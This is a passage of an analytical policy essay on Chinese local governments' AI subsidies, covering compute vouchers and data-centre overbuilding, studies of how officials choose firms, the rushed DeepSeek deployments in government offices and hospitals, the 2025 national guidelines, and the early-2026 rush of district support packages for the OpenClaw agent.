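In early 2025 the NDRC began a national review of computing centres. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that projects would need an agreement with a buyer of the computing power and a minimum rate of use. The purchase agreement is a sensible test because somebody must promise to pay before construction starts, but it works less well if a city can tell one of its own companies to sign.

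In May 2025, the industry ministry published a plan to connect existing computing centres in a national network. Gong (2025), in *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*, reports that it called for common standards by 2026. Vouchers also help to fill empty data centres. In many cities, small firms can spend them at local centres, and Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* describes making better use of the new centres as one of the policy's purposes. A compute voucher may therefore help a firm to adopt AI and also bring customers to a centre that the city shouldn't have built. The need for those customers gives officials a reason to steer buyers towards whatever chips are idle nearby.

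A year after the NDRC's review began, local governments were still competing. In May 2026 the state news magazine *Liaowang* published *警惕算力招商内卷* (王圣志, 朱程 and 陆华东, 2026), an investigation into cities that use cheap computing to attract AI companies. The title warns of "involution", the Chinese term for competition in which rivals copy and outspend one another for little gain. Officials in the Yangtze delta told the reporters they knew AI policy should suit local conditions but feared missing an opportunity or falling behind neighbouring cities.

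One delta city is strong in manufacturing but has little local demand for computing. It offered vouchers like its neighbours', and some went unclaimed. Another place built a large computing centre although local demand amounted to less than a third of its capacity. The second mistake cost much more, because a city spends almost nothing on an unclaimed voucher but can't recover what it spent on a computing centre. Officials who don't know how much demand there is can find out by offering vouchers before they build.

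Richer cities offer much more. *Liaowang* reports that one southern city pays each firm that rents computing power up to 10 million yuan a year, while a north-eastern provincial capital pays at most 1 million. Some large delta cities refund 50% of the cost, and in some places a firm can combine subsidies from several levels of government. A 50% refund from the city and 20% from the district would leave a firm paying 30% of the price, which makes it much less choosy about what it buys.

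Officials also found ways round the limits on building, adding capacity that a count of approved centres would miss. In some places a private company leads the project, builds part of the capacity, leases the rest and helps attract other firms. In others, a state-owned company buys servers and offers local computing without formally building a centre. The head of one state firm told *Liaowang* that this avoids Beijing's informal instructions, strains the firm's cash less and leaves it owning the processors.

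Another state-firm manager said the city wanted cheap computing to attract companies, and the state firm had to provide it at a loss because private suppliers refused to. The subsidy goes to the users, while the firm earns enough to cover its centre's running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment. This loss doesn't appear in the voucher budget, so an evaluation that counted only vouchers would underestimate the cost of the policy.

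The competition also rewards firms for moving. A software company from Jiangsu province set up a joint venture in Shanghai after the city offered computing subsidies and help in finding a partner. One official worried that other firms were opening local branches just for the money, and said that cities eager for investment find it hard to judge whether such a firm can contribute anything. If a company moves to another city without doing anything differently, the country has spent public money only to shift business from one city to the other.

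Subsidies don't explain every move. A Suzhou chip-design software company moved its headquarters to Shanghai in early 2026, and its deputy general manager, Yao Feng, said it went for the industry there and the chance to test its products with customers. Several other people *Liaowang* interviewed agreed that firms need customers and trials more than cheap computing. They may be right, but a company that has just taken a subsidy is unlikely to say it moved for the money.

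### Waste, or supply that came early?

AI use has since grown enormously. According to *Liaowang*, China's daily consumption rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion by March 2026. Some of the centres that looked excessive in early 2025 may therefore have been ready in time to meet this demand.

By late 2026 good chips were scarce. *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (中财网, 2026) reports that the monthly rent for a server with Nvidia's H100 processors in the region around Beijing rose 48%, from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November. The article relays research from stockbrokers who recommend companies in the rental business, so its forecasts of lasting shortage deserve some doubt. The rise in rents is harder to dismiss, because customers would be unlikely to pay that much more if equally good servers were idle nearby.

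There was still spare capacity elsewhere. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," said Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, at a conference covered in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Experts there said supply and demand were mismatched by chip model, time of day or year, and region. Sean reports that VNET, another data-centre operator, had 330 megawatts of capacity not yet in use in November 2026, although some of that may be new. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, from the Australian policy institute ASPI, argues that China's computing remains overbuilt and underused because cheap electricity doesn't by itself produce usable computing.

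It's hard to argue that China as a whole has built too much. Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China as underinvesting in data centres relative to American spending. Wu's *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (2026) reports that construction is speeding up again. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) describes a boom far from the coast, on former potato farms in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

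Demand from AI probably makes remote data centres more useful than they were. A delay of 30 milliseconds ruins a high-frequency share trade, but nobody notices it when waiting several seconds for an AI model's answer, and it matters even less in training. But *Liaowang* found that companies building models for particular industries tend to prefer computing with short delays, which is one reason cities want their own centres.

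Whether building early was worthwhile depends on how long a centre stood empty and what it could charge afterwards. Suppose a centre's chips last five years, and for the first 18 months customers use only a quarter of them. The centre has lost 1.125 years of full use, or 22.5% of its lifetime total. If it then fills up and charges 48% more than planned, it earns the equivalent of 5.6 years at the planned price, which is more than the five years its builders hoped for:

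(0.25 × 1.5) + (1.48 × 3.5) ≈ 5.6

The centre gets 3.9 years' worth if it fills up but its older chips earn no more than planned, and 1.25 years' worth if it stays three-quarters empty. A city that waited 18 months before building could have done better than any of these, as long as it could still buy the chips. That was uncertain because the United States tightened its export controls in January 2025, and a latecomer might not have been able to get the good Nvidia processors that an earlier centre already held.

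Sixth Tone compares the idle centres to the "dark fibre" of the 1990s. American companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and by some estimates 85% to 95% of it went unused for years, until Google, Facebook and Netflix used the cheap capacity to grow. Unused fibre loses little value, and engineers can raise its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. AI chips, however, lose value every year as better ones come out. The building, power supply and cooling keep their value longer, so the comparison fits them better than it fits the chips.

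Solar panels are a closer Chinese precedent. According to Wang, state capital helped build the industry, and makers of panels and polysilicon, the material most panels are made from, ended up competing for shrinking returns. Wang argues that such excess capacity is bad for investors but helps a technology spread, because it lowers prices, speeds up improvement and pushes companies to sell abroad. Similarly, competition among China's many AI developers cut the price of calling a model by more than 90%, which helped ordinary buyers more than a 50% voucher would have.

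Computing centres don't fit the solar pattern as well. A manufacturer can ship surplus panels to any country, and they will produce power for decades, but an hour of computing that nobody buys is lost. Low prices also don't help a firm whose software won't run on a centre's chips.

The early excess seems to have been partly capacity built ahead of demand and partly waste. Centres with widely used chips and good connections probably found customers, but the others probably lost much of their value before demand arrived. These reports don't show how large each part was, because none of them follows particular centres from 2025 to the end of 2026. Local governments deserve only limited credit for the centres that found customers, since many were trying to match their neighbours, not forecasting a thousandfold rise in token use.

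### Do officials pick good firms?

Officials who hand out grants or buy shares also have to choose among companies. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) tested how well they choose, using subsidies to nearly all companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018. These companies have to disclose the subsidies they receive, which rose from a total of $4 billion a year to $29 billion. The researchers estimated each company's productivity, meaning how much it sells for a given amount of staff, assets and materials, compared with others in its industry. They then examined whether more productive companies got more money the next year, and whether the money made companies more productive.

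The study found no sign that subsidies went to more productive firms or made firms more productive. With other characteristics held equal, a firm that was 10% more productive received about 0.4% less in subsidies the following year, while a firm with 10% more assets received nearly 8% more. When a firm's subsidies doubled, its productivity was about 0.8% lower that year, and about the same again a year later. Even subsidies for research or better equipment showed no clear benefit to productivity. Employment rose slightly in the year of a subsidy and then fell back, which suggests that some firms hired people while the money was coming in.

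These effects are small, and they don't prove that officials prefer bad firms. The negative link between productivity and later subsidies is statistically significant only for foreign-funded companies. Because the method compares each firm with itself in other years, it can show that a company doesn't get more money after becoming more productive, but not which of two applicants an official would choose. And if governments help firms that are already getting into trouble, productivity would fall after the subsidy even if the subsidy didn't cause the decline. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive for reasons like these.

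Interviews in three eastern cities suggest one reason subsidies might miss the best firms. Companies increasingly hire brokers who search for subsidies, prepare the applications and take a share of any award. The companies' managers may not know what a programme is for, and they don't necessarily change their plans to suit it. A large company that applies for everything through a broker will collect more than a better company that is busy with its customers.

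Studies of the same programme can reach conflicting answers depending on their method. Branstetter and colleagues cite studies of Innofund, which gives grants to small technology firms. One matched grant winners with similar firms and found that the fund chose more productive companies and improved them further. Another used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no improvement in survival, patents or venture funding. The second method is more convincing because firms on either side of a cut-off are alike in most ways, whereas a matched firm may differ from a grant winner in ways that the data don't show.

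### What bribery does to selection

*Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation* (Fang, Lerner and colleagues, 2019) examines how much corruption distorts the choice of firms for research subsidies. In China, mid-level officials make most of these decisions, whereas many Western countries use panels of experts. Fang and colleagues measured merit by the number of patents a firm got for its research spending, and corruption by the firm's spending on entertainment and travel, since Chinese firms have traditionally cultivated officials with meals and gifts. A firm one standard deviation above the average on either measure (above about five-sixths of firms, if the scores follow a bell curve) received roughly 10% more in subsidies relative to its sales.

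Fang and colleagues then studied two kinds of event that should have reduced corruption. China's anti-corruption campaign removed top officials from different provinces in different years, and the heads of provincial technology bureaus, which distribute the subsidies, changed from time to time. A company that had spent years entertaining one bureau head had to start again with the next. To separate the effect of these events from national trends, the researchers compared provinces before and after them with provinces where none had happened. After both kinds of event, merit counted for more and entertainment for less in deciding who received subsidies, and the link between subsidies and later patents became at least twice as strong.

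The published version covers 42 removed officials and 52 changes of bureau head. SCCEI's *How Anticorruption Enforcement Shapes R&D Subsidies and Firm Innovation in China*, a summary from Stanford, reports that once corruption had fallen, a rise of one standard deviation in subsidies was associated with 56% more innovation, measured by American patents. This doesn't show that the subsidies caused the increase, since better officials may have given money to firms that were going to innovate anyway.

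Entertainment spending is also an imperfect measure of corruption. During a campaign against lavish dinners, firms have good reason to record their dinners as something else, so entertainment spending would be a less reliable measure of bribery even if bribery continued. The changes of bureau head help with this problem because a routine departure gives firms no new reason to hide their spending. The campaign and the departures gave similar results, which makes the finding more believable.

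SCCEI also reports that in provinces that kept their leaders, officials stopped favouring firms that spent heavily on entertainment, presumably because they feared being punished for taking bribes. They didn't become better at rewarding merit, since the threat of punishment doesn't help an official recognise a good AI company.

Frequent transfers make officials short-sighted, but each transfer also breaks the relationship between an official and a favoured firm. A city might reduce both short-sightedness and favouritism by keeping its officials in post and changing the people who judge applications.

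### The case for state investors

Evidence from AI itself is more favourable. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced the investments of 1,863 government funds, which had put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms by 2023. The funds usually invest through other funds, so the researchers followed the money through up to four layers to the companies. They judged each company by how much AI software it produced before and after the investment.

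Government funds chose companies with weaker records than private funds did. When they received investment, privately backed firms had produced on average about three times as much software as government-backed ones. The government-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, and produced much more than firms that got no investment, but privately backed firms still had the highest total output.

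Measuring growth in percentages favours firms that start small. A government-backed firm that goes from one program to six has grown by 500%, while a private-backed firm that goes from three to fifteen has grown by only 400%, despite adding twelve programs rather than five. Counting programs also doesn't show whether customers use them or whether they are any good. The comparison with unfunded firms is better evidence, but it can't fully separate the effect of choosing good firms from the help any firm would get from a large investment.

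Private investors seem to take the government's choices seriously. Among firms that received both government and private funding, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund, especially if the firm had a weak record. Officials may have known something good about these firms. Or private investors may have expected government backing to bring contracts, permits and further support, which would make the investment profitable regardless of the firm's quality. Beraja and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, and they warn that giving officials so much discretion creates a risk of corruption.

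The three studies contradict one another less than they first appear to. Branstetter's and Fang's teams studied subsidies that officials give to established, listed companies without getting anything back. Beraja's team studied investments in younger firms, where the fund shares in the profits and losses and professional managers often choose the firms. The studies also measured success differently, and a company can register many new programs without becoming more productive. Together they suggest that officials choose better when they stand to lose from a bad choice and can't gain from it personally.

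Local knowledge may also be worth keeping. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds did better with companies from their own region than with companies elsewhere, even though the two groups had similar records beforehand. This is a reason not to move every decision to Beijing. A city could let local staff look for promising firms and have outside experts, chosen at random for each round, score the applications without knowing who recommended them. The city should also pay a large enough share of each award that a bad choice hurts its own budget.

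Vouchers reduce the need for officials to choose firms, because any eligible buyer can claim one and pick its own supplier. Cities still compete, though, if buyers have to register locally or spend the money at a local centre. The central government could pay part of the cost of any voucher scheme that lets firms buy from suppliers anywhere in the country and doesn't reward them for opening branches. Cities would then have less reason to build a centre just because a neighbour had one, and the centres with the most useful chips would fill up first.

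A national minimum would also matter for safety. A city that requires a costly security test may lose applicants to a neighbour that doesn't, even if both cities would prefer safer systems. If the test is required everywhere, neither city can attract firms by dropping it.

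## Buying AI for public offices

A firm that claims a voucher usually pays part of the bill and has to use the system it chose. An official who approves a purchase for a public office may do neither, because the money comes from a public budget and clerks or nurses use the system. The official can also take credit for the system on the day the office announces it.

Suppose a server with an AI model costs 500,000 yuan, and connecting it to the office's records and training the staff costs another 500,000 (the figures are invented). Over its life, the server would save 300,000 yuan of staff time on its own, or 1.8 million with the connection and training. A manager responsible for the office's workload would pay for both, and the office would gain 800,000 yuan. An official rewarded for adopting AI would get the same credit sooner by buying only the server, and so has good reason to stop there,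 even though the office would lose 200,000 yuan.

### DeepSeek in a box

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and use commercially for free. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek, according to a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding reported in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome 2025).

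Those deployments varied. Beijing's assistant answered companies' questions about registration and forms at any hour, and the city presented it as an "AI civil servant". Guiyang, a provincial capital in the south-west, used DeepSeek in a chatbot, its public hotline and an emergency dispatch system. An official said the dispatch system could help save lives by suggesting first aid. Shenzhen told residents that it had tested the model rigorously and that human staff would still be available around the clock. In February, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had urged governments to gauge demand and weigh the cost before deploying such systems.

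Local governments and state-owned firms mostly bought DeepSeek as an "all-in-one machine", a server sold with the model already installed. Chinese customers are more used to paying for equipment than for software, and a machine in an office's own server room keeps the office's data there.

ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* presents reporting by Erica Zhao of the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, who asked people in the industry how these machines were selling a few months after the rush. Only one leading vendor had received a repeat order, for two machines from a research institute. A salesperson said enquiries had dropped since April from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Vendors often advertised a finished application as soon as they had a deal, then adapted it to the customer's needs, which could take months.

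The first buyers mainly wanted to say they had adopted DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. They paid little attention to the software around the model or to which version would be worth its cost. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters. Smaller "distilled" versions imitate it and run on cheaper hardware, but are somewhat less capable. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the yearly cost at 2 million yuan or more for the full model, 100,000 to 300,000 for a version with 32 billion parameters and 50,000 to 100,000 for one with 7 billion. An office can announce that it has "deployed DeepSeek" with any of them. If nobody has decided what the model is for, the office may buy one that is too weak for complicated cases, or spend 2 million yuan a year on the full model for simple tasks such as proofreading notices.

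The companies that sold the most machines, such as H3C and a subsidiary of Inspur, already had close relationships with state firms and other large buyers. These relationships needn't mean corruption, since an office may reasonably trust the company that has maintained its servers for years. But they leave a newcomer with a better product little chance to show that it is better.

The drop in enquiries is weak evidence, because enquiries often fall once a craze has passed, and an office that bought a machine in March had little reason to want another by summer. The buyers' behaviour before the purchase is more revealing. Vendors said that hospital leaders would call them in for a demonstration and then ask no questions, which suggests that the leaders did not expect to depend on the product.

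### When the buyer is a hospital

An AI machine that sits unused in a district office wastes money, but one in a hospital can also harm patients if doctors use it and it gives wrong answers. At least 300 hospitals had started using DeepSeek by early March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). The Wire China counted more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May.

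Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals until late June 2025. They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. The first dated from 10 February, and 37 had been made within a month. The earliest study they found of DeepSeek's performance in health care was published on 28 February, and only one more appeared before April. Most of these hospitals therefore installed the model when there was almost no published evidence on how well it did medical work.

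The hospitals also gave the AI demanding tasks. Of the 58 deployments, many of which had several purposes, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis, 29 with clinical records, 28 with appointments and 23 with recommending treatment or medication. Hospitals mentioned a test before use for only 21 deployments and gave results for 13. No hospital explained which test cases it had used or how it had calculated its score. Only one of the 48 hospitals said that a physician had to take final responsibility.

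The hospitals that gave figures for diagnosis claimed 90% to 100% accuracy. In studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with a known correct answer, accuracy ranged from 62% to 89%. This gap doesn't prove that the hospitals exaggerated, because the studies covered different tasks, mostly with simulated patients, and none tested a system that a hospital had installed. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases. A model that gets 18 of 21 cases right could have a true accuracy from about 64% to 97%. Some hospitals may also have run careful tests that they didn't publish. But nobody outside the hospitals can check their figures, and a hospital that wants to look modern has little reason to publish a low one.

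In April 2025 four Chinese medical researchers, including Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University, asked in the medical journal *JAMA* whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". They warned that its tendency to produce plausible but false statements could lead to "substantial clinical risk", and they also worried about privacy, The Star reports. They thought hospitals were under pressure from "social media discourse" to install it, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Wong later told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, test and monitor an AI model in a hospital. He most feared that misdiagnoses would destroy trust in the technology and set it back by years.

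The Wire China reports that AI companies typically offer their products to leading hospitals for free, so that they can show off these "clients" to smaller hospitals that will have to pay. A manager at a county hospital might take a famous name on the client list as a sign of quality, when the famous hospital may have accepted the system because it was free.

Smaller hospitals also tend to get weaker models. In Lv and colleagues' sample, five of the six top hospitals that named a version had the full model. Among ten hospitals of various grades elsewhere, only two had it. The lowest-graded of the ten installed a distilled version, partly to improve treatment plans. A hospital like that probably has fewer specialists who would notice a bad suggestion.

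### Use, errors and benefits since the rush

A hospital can install DeepSeek without its doctors using it much. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions. About 43% said their institution had installed DeepSeek, but 80.4% of all respondents had never used it to help write clinical records. Many of them worked where it wasn't installed, but even if all 112 people who had used it this way worked where it was, they would make up only 45% of the respondents there. The rest may have used it for other tasks. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and online platforms, which probably attracted more AI enthusiasts than a random sample would have.

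Whether more use would benefit patients depends heavily on the task. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared records of the first senior ward round for patients with acute poisoning. Records by a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, averaged 2.56 errors, compared with 1.38 in physicians' own. Most of the difference came from omissions. The model and the physicians invented facts at similarly low rates. Omissions are harder than false statements for a doctor checking a draft to notice, because they leave nothing on the page.

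DeepSeek did better at checking what people had written. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, R1 found 89% of the errors in one set of reports and 83% in another. A system used this way can flag possible mistakes without changing the radiologist's work. Its value in a busy department also depends on how often it raises false alarms.

Such results come from tests. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on DeepSeek in medicine and found that most of it was of low quality and based on simulations. A study in Kenya gives hospitals a better example to follow. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics that were using an AI adviser. The system gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and the advice ended up in the final record in 67 of them.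 In 118 cases, it fully removed a risk that had been present in the clinician's first notes. A Chinese hospital could review its own records in the same way to measure both the harms and the benefits.

The case for AI is stronger where doctors are scarce. The Wire China describes a study in Luohe, a small city in Henan province, in which Baidu's Ernie Bot correctly diagnosed asthma and unstable angina, a heart condition, 77% of the time, compared with 25% for local physicians. It also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable drugs at alarmingly high rates, as Chinese physicians often do. A system that adds little in a famous Shanghai hospital could greatly improve care in a village clinic, so a health subsidy that favors prestigious hospitals probably sends money to the wrong places.

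### The October 2025 guidelines

Eight months after the rush began, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC jointly issued national guidance for government offices, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). Under the guidelines, an office should establish what it needs, how the system will work and which way of installing it is suitable before it deploys a model. For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, it should use only market-tested products that the developer has registered with the internet regulator. It can train a specialised model for harder work, such as helping law-enforcement officers or predicting market risks.

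The guidelines also discourage counties from buying their own systems. Provinces are to set up shared platforms, cities are to follow their province's requirements, and counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the models and computing resources of the government above them. This could save a lot of money. Suppose 80 counties would each spend 2 million yuan a year to run the full DeepSeek model, or 160 million in total. If they seldom all need it at once, a shared system a quarter of the combined size might serve them for 40 million. But a mistake in the shared system would affect all 80 counties, and a county official with an unusual need would have to persuade the province to meet it. Every connected county could also report that it had adopted AI even if nobody there had used it.

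AI is to have a "supportive" role. Offices must warn users about a model's limits, label what it produces and guard against errors when it serves the public, for example by having staff review its answers or by comparing several models. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed health professionals about using generative AI for clinical documents. The 56 regular users said they checked about 70% of its output line by line before putting it in the record, although 36 of them had come across a clinically relevant error. Those who trusted the AI more checked less. An office that expects staff to review every answer has to give them time to do so, which reduces the saving that justified the purchase.

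The guidelines warn against "digital formalism", digital projects that exist for show and add to people's work. Their examples include chasing the newest technology, building the same thing twice, neglecting a system after building it and forcing staff to use it. This closely resembles the DeepSeek rush. The guidelines also recommend a different way of buying, in which companies build and run the systems and the government pays according to use. If a system goes mostly unused, an office that pays this way gets a small bill that shows its finance department how little the system is used, whereas an office that bought a server has already spent the money.

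It is less clear what would make an office obey the guidelines. They are, in their own words, a "basic reference", and they set no penalties. They call for tests before launch, monitoring and performance evaluations, but don't specify who would judge the results or what would happen to an office that failed. Some of their requirements are backed by other measures, including the rules on generative AI services and the Party's campaign against formalism. The strongest control is probably financial. A province that runs the shared platform can refuse to pay for a county's separate machine, and central government bodies have to fit their AI projects into the national plan for government computing.

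Those controls are better suited to preventing duplicate purchases than useless ones. A provincial finance official can tell that a county wants a second server, but not whether clerks find the first one helpful. Local leaders also still have to meet the AI Plus targets, and a reference document without penalties is unlikely to influence them more than the prospect of promotion.

### Reported gains and lessons from early purchases

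Some public services do report gains. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report on government AI agents by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and Peking University, collects 32 examples:

- In one Shanghai neighbourhood, officials used to spend two to three weeks phoning or visiting elderly residents to recheck their eligibility for an allowance. A system that finds the right people and sends them a confirmation request has cut this to a few days.
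- On a government hotline in Guangdong, staff used to check the quality of fewer than 5% of calls. An AI system now checks all of them and has freed 90% of the labour that went into checking.
- In Chongqing, a system that sorts reports of problems around the city has reduced the average handling time by 40%, and repeat complaints by the same proportion.

These are the agencies' and suppliers' own figures, for projects that the institute selected as good examples. The Guangdong and Chongqing accounts could be right even though they come from the companies that supply the systems. The Shanghai and Guangdong accounts are more believable because they specify the job, how people did it before and what changed. The Chongqing account gives percentages without the original handling time or number of complaints.

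Usage figures can also be less impressive than they first appear. Shanghai's Baoshan district reports that its assistant had received 71,000 visits by November 2025 but had only 35,000 rounds of conversation, so more than half of the visits can't have included a question. Some of those visitors may have used its other functions, since it had also helped to prepare 31,000 documents. The district estimates that these documents saved companies about 13 million yuan, or roughly 420 yuan per document, which seems high for help with filling in a form.

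Hospitals have made similar claims. One in Fujian province said in early March, when it can't have had DeepSeek for long, that the system had cut the time a doctor spends on a discharge record from 45 minutes to about 8 (Fujian Daily, 2025). *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (Chen and Miao, 2025) cites a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. This may be the same case as a Xuzhou hospital described in The Wire China, where robots phone patients and a seven-hour job now takes ten minutes, a 42-fold gain. None of these figures shows whether the discharge records were correct or whether the calls found the patients who were getting worse.

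An office can learn what it needs from a disappointing purchase, and other offices may learn from it too. A sales representative told Leiphone that new customers had become more cautious after seeing the trouble the first ones were in. The Chinese institute's report lists some problems found in early projects. Many agents run on the public internet while the records they need sit on a separate government network, so staff have to step in partway through a task. Some civil servants refuse to use the systems, and others trust them blindly. The report concludes that governments should ask how well an office's AI works instead of whether the office uses it.

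But an office can learn most of this from a small trial. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu et al., 2026) describes a two-month pilot in one division of the Mayo Clinic in the United States. At first clinicians used the model mostly for clinical reasoning and administrative tasks. Later they used it more for documentation, summaries and research. About 20 people answered each survey, so the evidence for this shift is only suggestive. Still, a hospital that chose a diagnostic system at the start might have bought the wrong product.

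*Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* reports similar priorities among staff at Boston Children's Hospital. Over 14 months, 13.6% of employees asked for access to the hospital's chatbot. Among those whose reasons the hospital recorded, 31% mainly wanted help with administrative work and 3% with clinical decisions. In China's top hospitals, 60% of deployments were meant to help with diagnosis. The comparison is loose, since the Chinese hospitals could list several purposes and the Boston chatbot was a general one. Still, it suggests that the uses staff ask for can differ a good deal from the uses that make a good announcement.

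Advice on buying carefully also came late. *Expert consensus on the deployment of DeepSeek in medical institutions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which drew on specialists from nearly 30 institutions, sets out what a hospital should assess before deployment, including its medical needs, equipment and legal risks, and what it should monitor afterwards. It appeared in May, when hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model.

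### Telling use from display

A reviewer who visits an office a year after it bought a system can look for four signs that people really use it. An office that cares mainly about appearances could fake all four, though some are harder to fake than others.

| Sign | What to ask for | How an office could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat order | A second order placed after months of use | Split one purchase into two |
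| Renewal from the office's own budget | A contract renewed after the subsidy or free trial ended | Get a higher-level body to cover the cost quietly |
| Active users | The share of intended users who did real work with it in an ordinary month | Order everyone to log in |
| Tasks retired | A form, step or older system that the office no longer uses | Drop it on paper while staff keep doing the work |

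Repeat orders are useful for judging a vendor, because a good product should bring back at least some customers. They are less useful for judging a single office, which may need only one machine or may now use the province's platform. Renewals are useful for judging both, because an office that gives up something else to keep paying for a system probably values it.

Active use is easy to count, but managers can easily order staff to log in. The reviewer should therefore look at what people did as well as how many logged in, and should choose a month without a training course or an official visit. A low number may still mean success. In an office of 300 people, for example, six clerks might handle all the business licences, and five of them might use the assistant every day. The reviewer could also ask to watch one of the clerks use it on a real case.

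A task that staff have stopped doing is the hardest sign to fake, because somebody would notice if the work went undone. On the Guangdong hotline, the reviewer could ask what the former call checkers do now. If they still listen to the same sample of calls and also correct the AI's reports, the system has added work. In a hospital, the reviewer should also ask what went wrong after staff stopped doing the task, since a department can save time by dropping a check that protected patients.

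A reviewer can also check the purchase file for signs that the office meant to use the system. An office that did will usually have written down the problem it wanted to solve, compared more than one product or version, and budgeted for connecting the system and training staff. If the file contains only a server invoice and a press release, the office probably didn't mean to use the system.

A city that subsidizes AI for public offices could build one of these signs into its rules by helping to pay for the first year and leaving the second year to the office's own budget. But officials would have to be free to cancel without it counting against them, or they would renew systems that nobody uses just to avoid admitting a mistake.

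## Deciding whether a new system is ready to be subsidised

Trials, renewals and audits take time, and a product can become popular before anyone has done them. This happened in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released in November 2025. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, explains that users connect OpenClaw to a separate AI model. OpenClaw then breaks a goal into steps, keeps a record of what it has done, and works through the user's email, calendar and messaging apps. Add-ons called skills, many written by volunteers, extend what it can do.

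Chinese users called running one "raising a lobster", after the logo. Local officials saw a way to attract "one-person companies", in which a single founder uses AI to do the work of a team.

### Drafts and warnings in March 2026

OpenClaw's faults were public before any district offered money for it. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* counts at least 110 disclosed vulnerabilities by 28 February. It also cites a February scan that found more than 135,000 installations exposed on the public internet. The next few weeks went as follows:

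- 6 March: Nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops.
- 7 March: Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published the first draft support package, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026).
- 9 March: The high-tech zone in Wuxi, near Shanghai, published its draft. The smaller city of Changshu announced one that evening, as GMT8 Press' *Changshu plans to support "one-person companies" with up to 6 million yuan* (2026) reports.
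- 10 March: Officials in Hefei, a provincial capital, announced 15 measures for their own high-tech zone. The national cyber emergency centre issued an alert that called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", according to China Daily (2026).
- 11 March: News broke that state bodies had told staff to keep OpenClaw off office devices. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued guidance on reducing the risks, according to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*.
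- 13 March: A centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were open to attack from the internet.
- 16 March: Guangdong, Longgang's province, issued a three-year plan to support one-person AI companies, described in *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026).
- 22 March: The emergency centre and an industry association published safety guidelines for users, companies and cloud hosts, as Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

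*China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) counts six districts with draft packages within a week, including Xiaoshan in Hangzhou and Qixia in Nanjing.

The restrictions varied more than some headlines suggested. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes bans for some employees, including on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices only required staff to get approval first. Reuters heard of the same mix from two sources of its own and couldn't establish how far the ban extended.

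Other parts of the state were promoting OpenClaw at the same time, so a firm would have found mixed evidence of Beijing's opinion of it. A state-backed computing platform offered each user 10 million free tokens. Futian, another Shenzhen district, launched a version for its own civil servants that weekend. According to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026), this version checks seven types of document for a health permit within minutes, a job that used to take up to a working day. The supplier's chief scientist said it ran inside the government's network under existing security, so it may have been much safer than a copy on a clerk's laptop.

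### What three districts offered

The Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* is the most detailed draft. Xinhua's *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”* (2026) summarises the Wuxi and Hefei packages, and Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* adds some detail on Hefei.

| | Longgang | Wuxi high-tech zone | Hefei high-tech zone |
|---|---|---|---|
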